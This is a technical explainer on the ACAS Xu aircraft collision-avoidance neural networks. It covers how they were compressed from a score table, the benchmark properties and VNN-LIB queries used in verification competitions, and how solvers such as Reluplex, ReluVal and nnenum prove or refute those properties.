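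Julian and colleagues first tried pruning, which removes connections whose weights are close to zero. They removed 2% of the connections at a time and retrained the network after each cut. Image-recognition networks can lose 90% of their connections this way without getting worse, but the ACAS Xu network's error rate had doubled by the time 60% were gone, and at 80% its advice changed drastically. Removing 60% would also have saved little time, because skipping the missing connections takes some bookkeeping.

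Julian and colleagues got better results by splitting the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of nine τ values and five previous advisories, and training a small network on each part. MathWorks' software tutorial *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists the τ values as 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. Since τ and the previous advisory determine which network to use, each network needs only the other five variables as inputs.

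Each small network has about 11,000 parameters, roughly a fiftieth of the large one. All 45 together take up about as much memory as the large network, but the system evaluates only one of them for each state. This made the networks 3% faster than the table. Using small networks also shortened training, because each took about two hours and four processors could train all 45 within a day.

Speed comparisons depend heavily on the hardware. On a desktop computer, Boniol and colleagues measured an average of 1.6 microseconds for a small network and 123 microseconds for a table lookup. On a BeagleBone Green, a small embedded board, the network averaged 514 microseconds, and the table did not fit in memory.

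Boniol and colleagues also question splitting by τ. The software that built their diagrams consistently placed the bits for τ last, which suggests that τ affects the choice of advisory less than the other variables do. A split along another variable might therefore have produced more accurate networks of the same size.

### Two corrections to the training data

The 45 networks were fast, but in a new set of 10 million simulated encounters, they initially allowed about 25% more NMACs than the table. Julian and colleagues found two causes, both in how the training data represented the table's penalties.

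One was a penalty for announcing "clear of conflict" too early. It applies after a turn advisory if the two aircraft, flying straight on, would pass within 4,000 ft of each other. To find that distance, place the ownship at the origin, flying along the x-axis, and let x and y be the intruder's position. The intruder's velocity relative to the ownship is

dx = v_int · cos(ψ) − v_own, dy = v_int · sin(ψ),

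the time to closest approach is

t = −(x · dx + y · dy) / (dx² + dy²),

and the distance at that time is

√((x + t · dx)² + (y + t · dy)²).

For example, both aircraft might fly at 200 ft/s, with the intruder straight ahead and crossing at a right angle. If the intruder is 5,700 ft away, the aircraft will pass 4,031 ft apart, and there is no penalty. At 5,600 ft they will pass 3,960 ft apart, and the full penalty applies.

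Unlike most penalties, this one doesn't fade gradually into neighboring states as the dynamic programming works backward in time, because it disappears once the system issues "clear of conflict" and the previous advisory is no longer a turn. This creates a sharp-edged band of states that extends far from the ownship. The score for "clear of conflict" is −15 or lower inside the band and, at long range, close to zero just outside it.

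A ReLU network is continuous, so it can only approximate such a jump with a steep slope. Fitting the slope takes many of its units, and because all states share the same weights, the fit also gets worse elsewhere. Julian and colleagues therefore removed the penalty from the training data. The penalty depends only on the formulas above, so the system can calculate it in flight and add it to the network's output. The new networks were more accurate, even at close range.

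The other problem was that the networks responded less than the table did to online costs, the penalties that ACAS X adds to the scores during a lookup. This happened because the asymmetric loss favors overestimating the best advisory's score and underestimating the others, which widens the gap between them. Developers use online costs to tune the system without recomputing the table. For example, one lowers the scores of "clear of conflict" and the weak turns after a strong turn advisory, so that the strong turn does not end too soon.

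Suppose the table scores "clear of conflict" at −2.0 and "strong left" at −2.5. An online cost of 1 lowers "clear of conflict" to −3.0, so the system continues the strong turn. A network might give −1.8 and −3.1 for the same state. The same online cost then lowers "clear of conflict" only to −2.8, so the system ends the turn.

To correct this, Julian and colleagues applied the online costs before choosing which advisory the loss should treat as best. In the example, that advisory would be "strong left", and training would then penalize a network for underestimating its score.

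| System | NMAC probability | Encounters with an alert | With a reversal | With a split alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| 45 networks, original data | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| Penalty removed from data | 1.564 × 10⁻⁴ | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| Online costs also used in training | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

A split alert occurs when the system declares "clear of conflict" before the threat has passed, then resumes the alert. This test used a newer version of the table, which the developers had revised to reduce split alerts, so its results are not comparable with those from the 1.5 million earlier encounters.

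Each correction made the networks behave more like the table. The first set seems to have allowed more NMACs partly because it alerted less often, and the alert rate rose as the NMAC rate fell. The final networks did better than the table on everything except reversals, but their 1.4% advantage on NMACs is too small to show that they are safer. Julian and colleagues conclude that the compressed system performs as well as the original.

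### How a network can beat its own table

A network can outperform the table it approximates because the two differ between grid points. The table rounds each state to the nearest point, so its advice changes in jumps, and the edge of an alerting region looks like a staircase. The network's edge is smooth, and in some places it lies farther out than the staircase, which produces an earlier alert.

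Alerting a few seconds earlier can change the outcome of an encounter. In one simulation, the network alerted seven seconds before the table and avoided an NMAC that occurred with the table. In another, described in the 2016 paper, both systems advised a left turn, but the table advised it too late for the aircraft to pass in front of the intruder. That aircraft reversed its turn to pass behind but ran out of time.

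These gains may depend on the choice of encounters. The 2016 simulations focused on near misses, where an earlier alert is most useful. In ordinary traffic, alerting earlier could lead to more unnecessary alerts, and Julian and colleagues wrote that a broader set of encounters was needed to test this.

### What the averages leave open

On a grid of 120 million states, a policy error of 2.02% means about 2.4 million wrong advisories. Many are probably harmless, such as a weak turn in place of a strong one when the intruder is still far away. The percentage does not show how many are dangerous, or whether they are in neighboring states, so that an aircraft could meet several in a row.

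The simulation averages have a similar weakness. The final networks avoided some NMACs that the table allowed, but the total number of NMACs was almost the same for both. Unless those cases are very rare, the networks must also have caused nearly as many NMACs that the table would have avoided.

Averages over the grid also give more weight to the easy states. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the published ACAS Xu networks with their tables, separating the states where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict" from those where it is a turn.

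| Previous advisory | Agreement on "clear of conflict" | Agreement on turns |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 97.8% | 57.4% |
| Weak left | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| Weak right | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| Strong left | 98.5% | 59.6% |
| Strong right | 98.2% | 59.9% |

If nine out of ten states were "clear of conflict", the network in the first row would match the score table in about 94% of states, even though it gets more than 40% of the turns wrong.

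The turn figures are far below the 90–94% that Julian and colleagues reported, but the two studies made different comparisons. Julian and colleagues tested the single large network against the table it was trained on. The tables used by Boniol and colleagues have about 90 million states for each previous advisory, or some 450 million in total, so they can't be the 120-million-state table from the 2018 study. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from changes to the table rather than errors in the networks. The difference between the two columns is still a good reason to report turns separately.

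A solver can find individual faults that don't show up in averages. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver of the same name and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks, describes an input for which one network's advisory contradicted the table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

### The networks used as benchmarks

The published ACAS Xu networks differ slightly from those described in the 2018 study. Both have six hidden layers, but the study's small networks have 45 units per layer, while the benchmark networks have 50, for a total of 300 ReLU units. The number 45 is easy to misread because it is also the number of networks.

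Each benchmark network has 13,305 parameters. The first layer has 5 × 50 weights and 50 offsets, each of the next five has 50 × 50 weights and 50 offsets, and the output layer has 50 × 5 weights and 5 offsets. Together, the 45 networks have 598,725 parameters, almost exactly as many as the single large network.

The VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS networks are considerably smaller.

| Network set | Networks | Inputs | Hidden layers | Outputs | Parameters per network | Total size |
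|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 | 5 | 6 of 50 units | 5 | 13,305 | 2.4 MB |
| HorizontalCAS (2019) | 40 | 3 | 5 of 25 units | 5 | 2,830 | 442 KB |
| VerticalCAS (2019) | 9 | 3 | 5 of 25 units | 9 | 2,934 | 103 KB |

HorizontalCAS networks need only range, bearing and relative heading as inputs, because the speeds are fixed. VerticalCAS networks take τ as an input, so nine of them are enough. Julian and Kochenderfer report that the HorizontalCAS networks give the correct advisory 97.9% of the time and the VerticalCAS networks 94.9%.

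They also report that the VerticalCAS networks reduce storage from 1.22 GB to 103 KB, a factor of about 12,000. This overstates the reduction, because the networks assume that the intruder flies level and have no input for its vertical rate, while the 1.22 GB table covers 39 rates. The part of the table for a level intruder takes about 32 MB, so the real factor is about 320. For HorizontalCAS, the reduction from 40.6 MB to 442 KB is a factor of about 90. The version of VerticalCAS that Christensen and colleagues used includes the intruder's vertical rate as a fourth input, so results for one version do not automatically apply to the other.

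Angles also cause a problem for the horizontal networks. Bearings of −180° and 180° both mean directly behind the ownship, but they lie at opposite ends of the input range, so a network can give them different scores. Christensen and colleagues suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which are the same at −180° and 180°.

In the ACAS Xu benchmark files, the lowest score is best, whereas in the 2018 study, the advisory with the highest score is selected. A program that picks the highest score from the benchmark files will therefore issue the worst advisory. The 2016 paper contains both conventions, with a formula that selects the highest score and text that describes the scores as costs. MathWorks avoids the problem by multiplying the last layer by −1 when it imports the networks.

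The copies used in VNN-COMP, the yearly verification competition, also have rescaled inputs and outputs. For example, a distance of 60,760 ft becomes (60,760 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 0.6799. All five outputs share the same offset and positive scale factor, so the lowest score is still the best, but anyone comparing a score with a fixed threshold has to convert the threshold too.

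## The ten properties and how they become solver queries

*Reluplex* defined ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, and the networks and properties together became a benchmark. In these networks, the lowest score is best.

In the table below, ρ is the distance to the intruder, θ is its bearing and ψ is its heading relative to the ownship's. Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians. Angles run counterclockwise, so the intruder is on the left when θ is positive. When ψ is close to π or −π, the intruder is flying in the opposite direction to the ownship. Where the table gives no limit, an input can take any value in the networks' range: up to 60,760 ft for distance, −π to π for angles, 100 to 1,200 ft/s for the ownship's speed and 0 to 1,200 ft/s for the intruder's. COC stands for "clear of conflict".

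| | Situation | Input region | Required output | Networks tested in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC scores at most 1,500 | All 45 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Same as property 1 | COC does not have the highest (worst) score | The 36 whose previous advisory is a turn |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, approaching | ρ 1,500 to 1,800; θ −0.06 to 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC does not have the lowest (best) score | 42: all except previous COC with τ = 60, 80 or 100 s |
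| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower | ρ 1,500 to 1,800; θ −0.06 to 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; v_int 700 to 800 | COC does not have the lowest score | The same 42 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | ρ 250 to 400; θ 0.2 to 0.4; ψ −π to −π + 0.005; v_own 100 to 400; v_int 0 to 400 | Strong right is lowest | Previous COC, τ = 0 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away | ρ 12,000 to 62,000; θ 0.7 to π or −π to −0.7; ψ −π to −π + 0.005 | COC is lowest | Previous COC, τ = 0 |
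| 7 | Large vertical separation | Any | Neither strong turn is lowest | Previous COC, τ = 100 s |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left" | θ −π to −0.75π; ψ −0.1 to 0.1; both speeds 600 to 1,200 | Weak left or COC is lowest | Previous weak left, τ = 100 s |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right" | ρ 2,000 to 7,000; θ −0.4 to −0.14; ψ −π to −π + 0.01; v_own 100 to 150; v_int 0 to 150 | Strong left is lowest | Previous weak right, τ = 5 s |
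| 10 | Intruder far away | ρ 36,000 to 60,760; θ 0.7 to π; ψ −π to −π + 0.01; v_own 900 to 1,200; v_int 600 to 1,200 | COC is lowest | Previous strong left, τ = 20 s |

Properties 1, 2, 6 and 10 concern needless alerts, since a distant intruder should not make the ownship turn. In properties 6 and 10, the intruder also flies in the opposite direction and is at least 40° off the ownship's nose. An intruder 12,000 ft away will therefore pass at least 7,700 ft to one side if it is still ahead, and is flying away if it is already behind.

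Properties 3 and 4 require an alert when the intruder is straight ahead, and accept any of the four turns. Properties 5 and 9 require a particular turn. In property 9, the oncoming intruder is 8° to 23° to the right and the previous advisory was "weak right", so the ownship has been turning toward it and must reverse its turn. Properties 7 and 8 apply when the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for another 100 seconds, so a strong turn is unnecessary.

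### From a property to a query

For example, Property 3 sets only minimums for the heading ψ and the two speeds, so its solver query uses the maximums from the networks' input range, which are π for ψ and 1,200 ft/s for each speed.

The benchmark networks take scaled inputs, so the ranges must be scaled too, by subtracting an offset from each value and dividing by a constant. For the angles and speeds, the offset is the midpoint of the input range and the constant is its width. The scaled ranges match the bounds in CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a platform that translates one specification for several solvers.

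| Input | Physical range | Conversion | Scaled range |
|---|---|---|---|
| X0: distance ρ | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | (ρ − 19,791.091) / 60,261 | −0.303531 to −0.298553 |
| X1: bearing θ | −0.06 to 0.06 | θ / 2π | −0.009549 to 0.009549 |
| X2: heading ψ | 3.10 to π | ψ / 2π | 0.493380 to 0.5 |
| X3: ownship speed | 980 to 1,200 ft/s | (v_own − 650) / 1,100 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| X4: intruder speed | 960 to 1,200 ft/s | (v_int − 600) / 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

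The next step is to negate the property. A solver searches for an input that meets a list of constraints, so the query must describe a counterexample rather than the desired behavior. Property 3 requires at least one turn to score lower than COC, so in a counterexample the COC score is less than or equal to each of the other four scores.

The constraints then go into a file in VNN-LIB, the standard query language for neural network verification. In version 1.0, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, explain, names that begin with X stand for inputs and names that begin with Y for outputs. Here Y0 is the score for COC, and Y1 to Y4 are the scores for the four turns. With the bounds rounded to six decimals, the constraints for property 3 are:

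```
(assert (>= X0 -0.303531))
(assert (<= X0 -0.298553))
(assert (>= X1 -0.009549))
(assert (<= X1  0.009549))
(assert (>= X2  0.493380))
(assert (<= X2  0.5))
(assert (>= X3  0.3))
(assert (<= X3  0.5))
(assert (>= X4  0.3))
(assert (<= X4  0.5))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
(assert (<= Y0 Y2))
(assert (<= Y0 Y3))
(assert (<= Y0 Y4))
```

The network is in a separate file, usually in ONNX format, so the same query works for any of the 45 networks. The solver looks for an input that makes all fourteen lines true. If none exists, it reports UNSAT and the property holds. If it finds one, it reports SAT, and reversing the scaling turns the input back into an encounter. For example, X0 = −0.30 is a distance of −0.30 × 60,261 + 19,791 = 1,713 ft.

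Someone who assumed that the highest score was best would reverse the last four lines. The solver would then determine whether COC can be the worst advisory, and its answer would not reveal the mistake. Formulas for property 3 can also differ on ties for the lowest score. The CAISAR tutorial's first formula allows them, but its final version counts them as violations, as the query above does.

Other properties have more complicated negations. Property 5 fails if any of four advisories scores lower than strong right, so its query joins four alternatives with "or". Property 7 fails if strong left is lowest or if strong right is lowest, and each alternative needs four inequalities. Property 6 also has alternatives in its inputs, because the intruder may be on either side. Marabou, one of the solvers in the tutorial, does not accept "or", so CAISAR splits the goal into several queries and combines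 the answers. In property 1, the threshold of 1,500 becomes 3.9911 in scaled units.

### What version 2.0 of the query language adds

Version 1.0 assumes a single network with one input list and one output list. That is enough to express all ten properties, but not to compare two runs of a network. *Reluplex* described one such comparison in 2017, global robustness, which requires that any two inputs within a small distance of each other receive nearly equal scores. The query needs two copies of the network, and the 2017 solver could prove the property only for small networks.

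Another example is a query about how far a network departs from the left-right symmetry of its score table. The query needs an encounter, its mirror image and the network's scores for both. Under version 1.0, users had to merge two copies of the network into one file. Roy and colleagues object that a solver then cannot reuse bounds from one copy for the other, and that the merged network is not the one that will run in service.

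*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025. A query can now declare several networks and specify that two of them are identical, or that they have the same structure but different weights, such as one network before and after retraining. It can also constrain hidden layers, and networks can have several separate inputs and outputs.

Queries in version 2.0 also specify the type of number. Version 1.0 did not specify whether solvers should calculate with real numbers or with the rounded numbers that computers use. These differ even for a value as simple as 0.6, which has no exact binary representation.

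The 2026 competition included two new sets of ACAS Xu queries that compare networks in this way, one about monotonicity and one about networks with the same structure. Even version 2.0 cannot directly describe an encounter. A query could link the networks that issue two successive advisories, but the aircraft's motion between those advisories involves sines and cosines, and the language has only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

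### Why there are 186 instances

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) count 186 ACAS Xu instances in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Properties 1 to 4 each apply to all 45 networks, giving 180 instances, and properties 5 to 10 each apply to one network, giving the other six. The time limit of 116 seconds per instance follows from this number, since 186 × 116 seconds is just under the six hours the rules allow for a benchmark.

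The 2017 study had only 45 + 36 + 42 + 42 + 6 = 171 queries. For property 2, it left out the nine networks whose previous advisory is COC. For properties 3 and 4, it left out the three of those nine with τ values of 60, 80 and 100 seconds. *Reluplex* gives no reason, but one is easy to see for properties 3 and 4. The two aircraft will pass each other within seconds and stay vertically separated for at least a minute, so COC may well be the right advisory if no turn is in progress.

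Ladner and colleagues note that the original authors later checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. The competition does the same, and its solvers found six violations, three each for properties 3 and 4. In the competition report's list of verdicts, the violations are the seventh, eighth and ninth instances for each property. If the instances follow the numbering of the networks, these are the three networks that the 2017 study excluded.

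| Property | Instances | Hold | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 6 | 39 |
| 3 | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| 4 | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 186 | 139 | 47 |

Under the same numbering, property 2 fails on 34 of the 36 networks that the 2017 study tested. The study reported 35 failures, so one result has changed.

### How good the properties are as specifications

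Properties 1 and 2 account for 90 of the 186 instances and share an unusual input region. The ownship flies at 1,145 ft/s or more, about 678 knots, which is above the 600-knot limit in the ACAS Xu standard, while the intruder flies at 36 knots or less. In the networks' scaled units, the minimum distance of 55,947.691 ft is exactly 0.6, and the ownship and intruder speed bounds are 0.45 and −0.45. The region was apparently a corner of the input space chosen using round numbers rather than a specific aviation safety concern.

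Property 1 also constrains the advice very little, because it limits the score for COC but does not compare it with the other scores. All 45 networks satisfy it, yet 39 of them give COC the worst score somewhere in the same region.

Violating property 2 may not be a fault. The region includes intruders straight ahead, which the ownship would reach in 44 to 56 seconds at these speeds. *Reluplex* judged the violations acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. This tendency explains why the previous turn might score better than COC, but not why all four turns would.

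The penalty for announcing "clear of conflict" too early is a possible explanation, because it applies after a turn advisory even at long range. If the table behind the published networks included this penalty, a network that reproduced the table perfectly would violate property 2. Neither explanation covers the five violations on networks whose previous advisory is COC, which the 2017 study did not test.

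Some of the other properties require an alert when it is too late to help. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 ft apart and closing at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn of 3° per second would move the ownship only about 22 ft sideways in that time. In property 5, the aircraft are within 400 ft of each other and have lost vertical separation, so an NMAC is already under way.

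The table may not have entries for the distances in property 5. If the scaling constant for distance is the width of the training range, as it is for the other inputs, the shortest distance in the training data was 60,760 − 60,261 = 499 ft. Property 5 covers distances of 250 to 400 ft, so the network would have to extrapolate.

None of the ten properties requires the aircraft to avoid a collision. A network could even satisfy properties 3 and 4 by turning toward the intruder. According to the CAISAR tutorial, one might want to verify that a network never gives an advisory that may lead to a collision. *Reluplex* left this verification to future work and suggested combining its solver with an existing method that finds collision-free regions for a lookup table.

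These weaknesses matter much less when the aim is to test solvers. CAISAR attributes the benchmark's popularity to its small number of inputs and their well-defined meaning. A counterexample consists of five physical quantities, so an engineer can draw the encounter and look up the table's advice for it. The image benchmark VGGNet16 has 150,528 input values, and its properties require only that small changes to an image leave its label unchanged. The ACAS Xu regions can be much larger than the neighborhood of one data point, and property 7 covers a network's entire input range.

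ACAS Xu is also useful because some of its instances hold and others are violated. In the 2026 competition, solvers proved all 194 instances of the NN4Sys benchmark, so a program that always answered "holds" would have been right every time. On ACAS Xu, it would have been wrong 47 times. But 39 of these violations concern property 2, and six more are on networks that the original study excluded from properties 3 and 4. The remaining two concern properties 7 and 8. *Reluplex* confirmed that the counterexample to property 8 was a real disagreement with the score table, but the 2017 solver ran out of time on property 7.

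## How solvers prove or refute a property

The query for property 3 asks a solver to search infinitely many inputs. Solvers do this by bounding the network's output over a whole region at once, and by dividing the region when the bounds are too loose to settle the question. They differ mainly in how they compute the bounds and where they divide. A toy network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show this:

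y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

The property is that y never exceeds 1. It holds because y is the absolute value of x, but a solver has to prove this from the weights.

### Bounding and splitting

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which passes a lower and an upper limit through each step of the calculation. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1. Their sum, y, therefore lies between 0 and 2. This is correct but doesn't show whether y can exceed 1. The upper limit is too high because the method adds the largest values of both terms, although one term is largest at x = 1 and the other at x = −1.

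Splitting the range at x = 0 solves this. On the right half, −x is never positive, so the second ReLU outputs 0 and y is at most 1. By symmetry, y is also at most 1 on the left half. The property therefore holds over the whole range.

Another remedy is a better description of the ReLU. Interval arithmetic treats a ReLU's output as unrelated to its input, whereas a straight line can preserve some of the connection. If the input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

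ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l),

because the graph of ReLU bends upward and never rises above the line between its end points. With l = −1 and u = 1, the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2. Adding the limits for both units gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, and the property follows without a split.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that several early solvers follow a common scheme called branch and bound. The solver keeps a list of regions, which at first contains only the property's input region. It takes a region from the list and bounds the network's output over it. If the bounds prove the property for that region, the solver drops the region. If it finds a counterexample, the property is false and the solver stops. Otherwise it splits the region and puts the parts back on the list. Once the list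 is empty, the solver has proved the property.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) calls a solver sound if its proofs and counterexamples are always correct, and complete if it always finds one or the other in finite time. Interval arithmetic alone is sound but incomplete, as the toy network shows. Repeatedly halving the input region makes it complete, except that it can go on splitting forever when a property has no margin. For example, interval arithmetic can't prove that ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) ≤ 0 for positive x, because its upper bound stays above zero on every piece, however small.

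### Reluplex, step by step

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, which are lists of linear equations and limits on variables. Call the input of the first ReLU a and its output a⁺, and the input and output of the second b and b⁺. The toy network then consists of three linear equations,

a = x, b = −x, y = a⁺ + b⁺,

and two ReLU pairs, a⁺ = ReLU(a) and b⁺ = ReLU(b). Simplex can handle everything except the pairs. Reluplex therefore lets the pairs be wrong for a while and repairs them as it goes.

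Simplex assigns a value to every variable. Some variables are free to change, and the equations determine the rest. An update changes a free variable and recalculates the dependent ones. If a dependent variable is outside its limits, a pivot rewrites the equations to swap it with a free variable, so that an update can change it directly. If no free variable can change in a direction that would move the dependent variable toward its limits, the linear program has no solution.

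The worked example in *Reluplex* uses the same equations as the toy network. The task is to find an x between 0 and 1 for which y is between 0.5 and 1. All values start at zero.

| Step | x | a | a⁺ | b | b⁺ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: y is too low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise y, and a⁺ with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Repair the pair a, a⁺ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
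| Restore a = x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore b = −x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row, every equation and limit holds and every ReLU pair is correct, so Reluplex reports SAT with x = 0.5. It never had to decide in advance which ReLUs were active, that is, had positive inputs. The paper describes the network's output as always equal to its input, but with these equations that is true only when x is not negative, as in this query.

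Repairs alone are not enough when no solution exists. Suppose the query allows x between −1 and 1 and requires y ≥ 1.1. (We use 1.1 because simplex needs an extension to handle the strict inequality y > 1.) Neither a⁺ nor b⁺ can exceed 1, but a⁺ = 1 and b⁺ = 0.1 satisfy the linear program. Repairing the first pair sets x to 1, which makes b −1, so b⁺ should be 0. Repairing the second pair sets b to 0.1 and x to −0.1, which breaks the first pair again.

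After repairing the same pair five times, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases. If a ≤ 0, then a⁺ is 0 and b⁺ would have to be at least 1.1, above its limit. If a ≥ 0, then x ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0, so b⁺ is 0 and a⁺ would have to be at least 1.1. Both cases fail, so Reluplex reports UNSAT.

In the second case, knowing the sign of a was enough to fix the other ReLU. Reluplex makes such deductions throughout the search, in a step called bound tightening. When an equation expresses one variable in terms of others, their bounds imply a bound on that variable, which may then tighten other bounds. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed all the others.

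Contradictory limits also show which splits to undo. After eight nested splits, the solver may find a contradiction that already followed from the first five. It can then undo the last three together instead of trying their other cases one by one.

These measures matter because there are too many combinations to try them all. With 300 ReLUs, each active or inactive, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex paper compares its solver with five general-purpose ones on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks. Each query tested whether one output could reach a certain value, and in each case it could. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. Of the four SMT solvers, which combine true-or-false reasoning with arithmetic, Yices and MathSat solved two queries each within four hours, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved three in about a second each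 but timed out whenever it had to split into cases.

### Why some networks defeat every solver

*Reluplex* includes a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, since it takes one run of the network, and that a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve a large family of problems with no known fast method. The harder part of the proof is showing that a network can encode a known difficult problem.

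The proof uses 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r))).

Each clause's result is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds the results of all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if some choice of values satisfies every clause. A solver that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

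One gap remains, because a network's inputs can take any value in a range, including fractions. Moving the toy network's crease to ½ closes this gap. The network then computes ReLU(p − ½) + ReLU(½ − p), which is the distance of p from ½. Requiring that distance to equal ½ leaves only 0 and 1 as possible values of p.

The published proof uses a different expression, ReLU(ε − p) + ReLU(p − 1 + ε) for a very small ε, and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this condition allows every p from 0 to 1, including ½, where the result is 0. The theorem still holds with the replacement above.

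This construction needs one input for each true-or-false variable, so it shows that some networks with many inputs are hard to verify, but not that networks with five inputs are.

### The results of 2017

Before Reluplex, specialized tools handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, far fewer than the 300 in an ACAS Xu network. The table gives the total time for each group of queries.

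| Property | Networks | Verdict | Total time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | Holds | 109.6 hours | 1,522,384 |
| 1 | 4 | Time-out | | |
| 2 | 1 | Holds | 8 minutes | 88,388 |
| 2 | 35 | Violated | 22.9 hours | 284,515 |
| 3 | 42 | Holds | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| 4 | 42 | Holds | 3.5 hours | 23,940 |
| 5 | 1 | Holds | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| 6 | 1 | Holds | 50.1 hours | 548,496 |
| 7 | 1 | Time-out | | |
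| 8 | 1 | Violated | 11.1 hours | 116,697 |
| 9 | 1 | Holds | 27.7 hours | 227,002 |
| 10 | 1 | Holds | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

Reluplex decided 166 of the 171 queries, and the listed times add up to about ten days. Properties 3 and 4, which cover small regions where the two aircraft are a few hundred yards apart, took an average of 11 and 5 minutes per network. Property 7, which has the largest region, timed out.

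A second experiment shows the effect of region size more directly. Reluplex checked whether one network's advisory stayed the same when each input changed by up to δ from a chosen point. For one of the five points, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, and about four hours at 0.1.

Several members of the Reluplex team later built Marabou, which keeps the simplex core but also accepts piecewise linear functions other than ReLU and calculates bounds across the whole network. Ladner and colleagues note that the original ACAS Xu queries took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The two-minute limit in the 2026 competition is realistic only because later solvers use better methods for computing bounds and splitting the problem.

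### ReluVal: formulas instead of numbers

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, which bounds each unit's value without using simplex. It improves on interval arithmetic by writing the bounds as formulas in the network's inputs, and it splits the input region when the bounds are too loose.

On the right half of the toy network's range, the first ReLU outputs exactly x and the second exactly 0, so ReluVal records y as the formula x. If a later unit calculated y − x, the formulas would cancel to 0. Interval arithmetic would use only the bounds on each number, 0 and 1, and would put the difference between −1 and 1. In a network with six layers, this kind of overestimation builds up from layer to layer.

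When a ReLU's input can have either sign, a formula for its output is no longer exact, so ReluVal replaces it with numeric bounds. On the full range from −1 to 1, this happens at both ReLUs, and ReluVal gets the same upper limit of 2 as interval arithmetic. It then halves the range and repeats the analysis on each half.

Splitting the input range in half can work even when the midpoint is not at x = 0, where the slope of y changes. If x ranges from −1 to 1.2 and the solver must decide whether y can exceed 1.2, the midpoint is 0.1. On the left part, the two ReLUs output at most 0.1 and 1, so y is at most 1.1. On the right part, y equals x and is at most 1.2. The left bound is looser than the true maximum of 1, but the two bounds still prove that y cannot exceed 1.2.

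The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that ReluVal requires the input region to be a box, with a separate range for each input. This suits ACAS Xu, since each of its ten properties has an input region made up of one or two boxes. On average, ReluVal was 200 times faster than the solver-based tools of its time.

### nnenum: following every piece exactly

Another approach avoids loose bounds by calculating the exact set of possible outputs. On the toy network, the input range is a line segment. The first layer turns it into the segment of points (x, −x), and the ReLUs bend that segment at x = 0. The solver follows each straight piece separately.

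To do this efficiently, the tool nnenum stores each piece as a star set. A star set contains all points of the form

c + Gα,

where c is a fixed point, G is a table of numbers, and α is a short list of numbers that must satisfy certain linear inequalities. A layer with weights W and offsets b changes c to Wc + b and G to WG, and leaves the inequalities alone. For an ACAS Xu network, α has five entries, one for each input, even when the star set describes a layer of 50 units.

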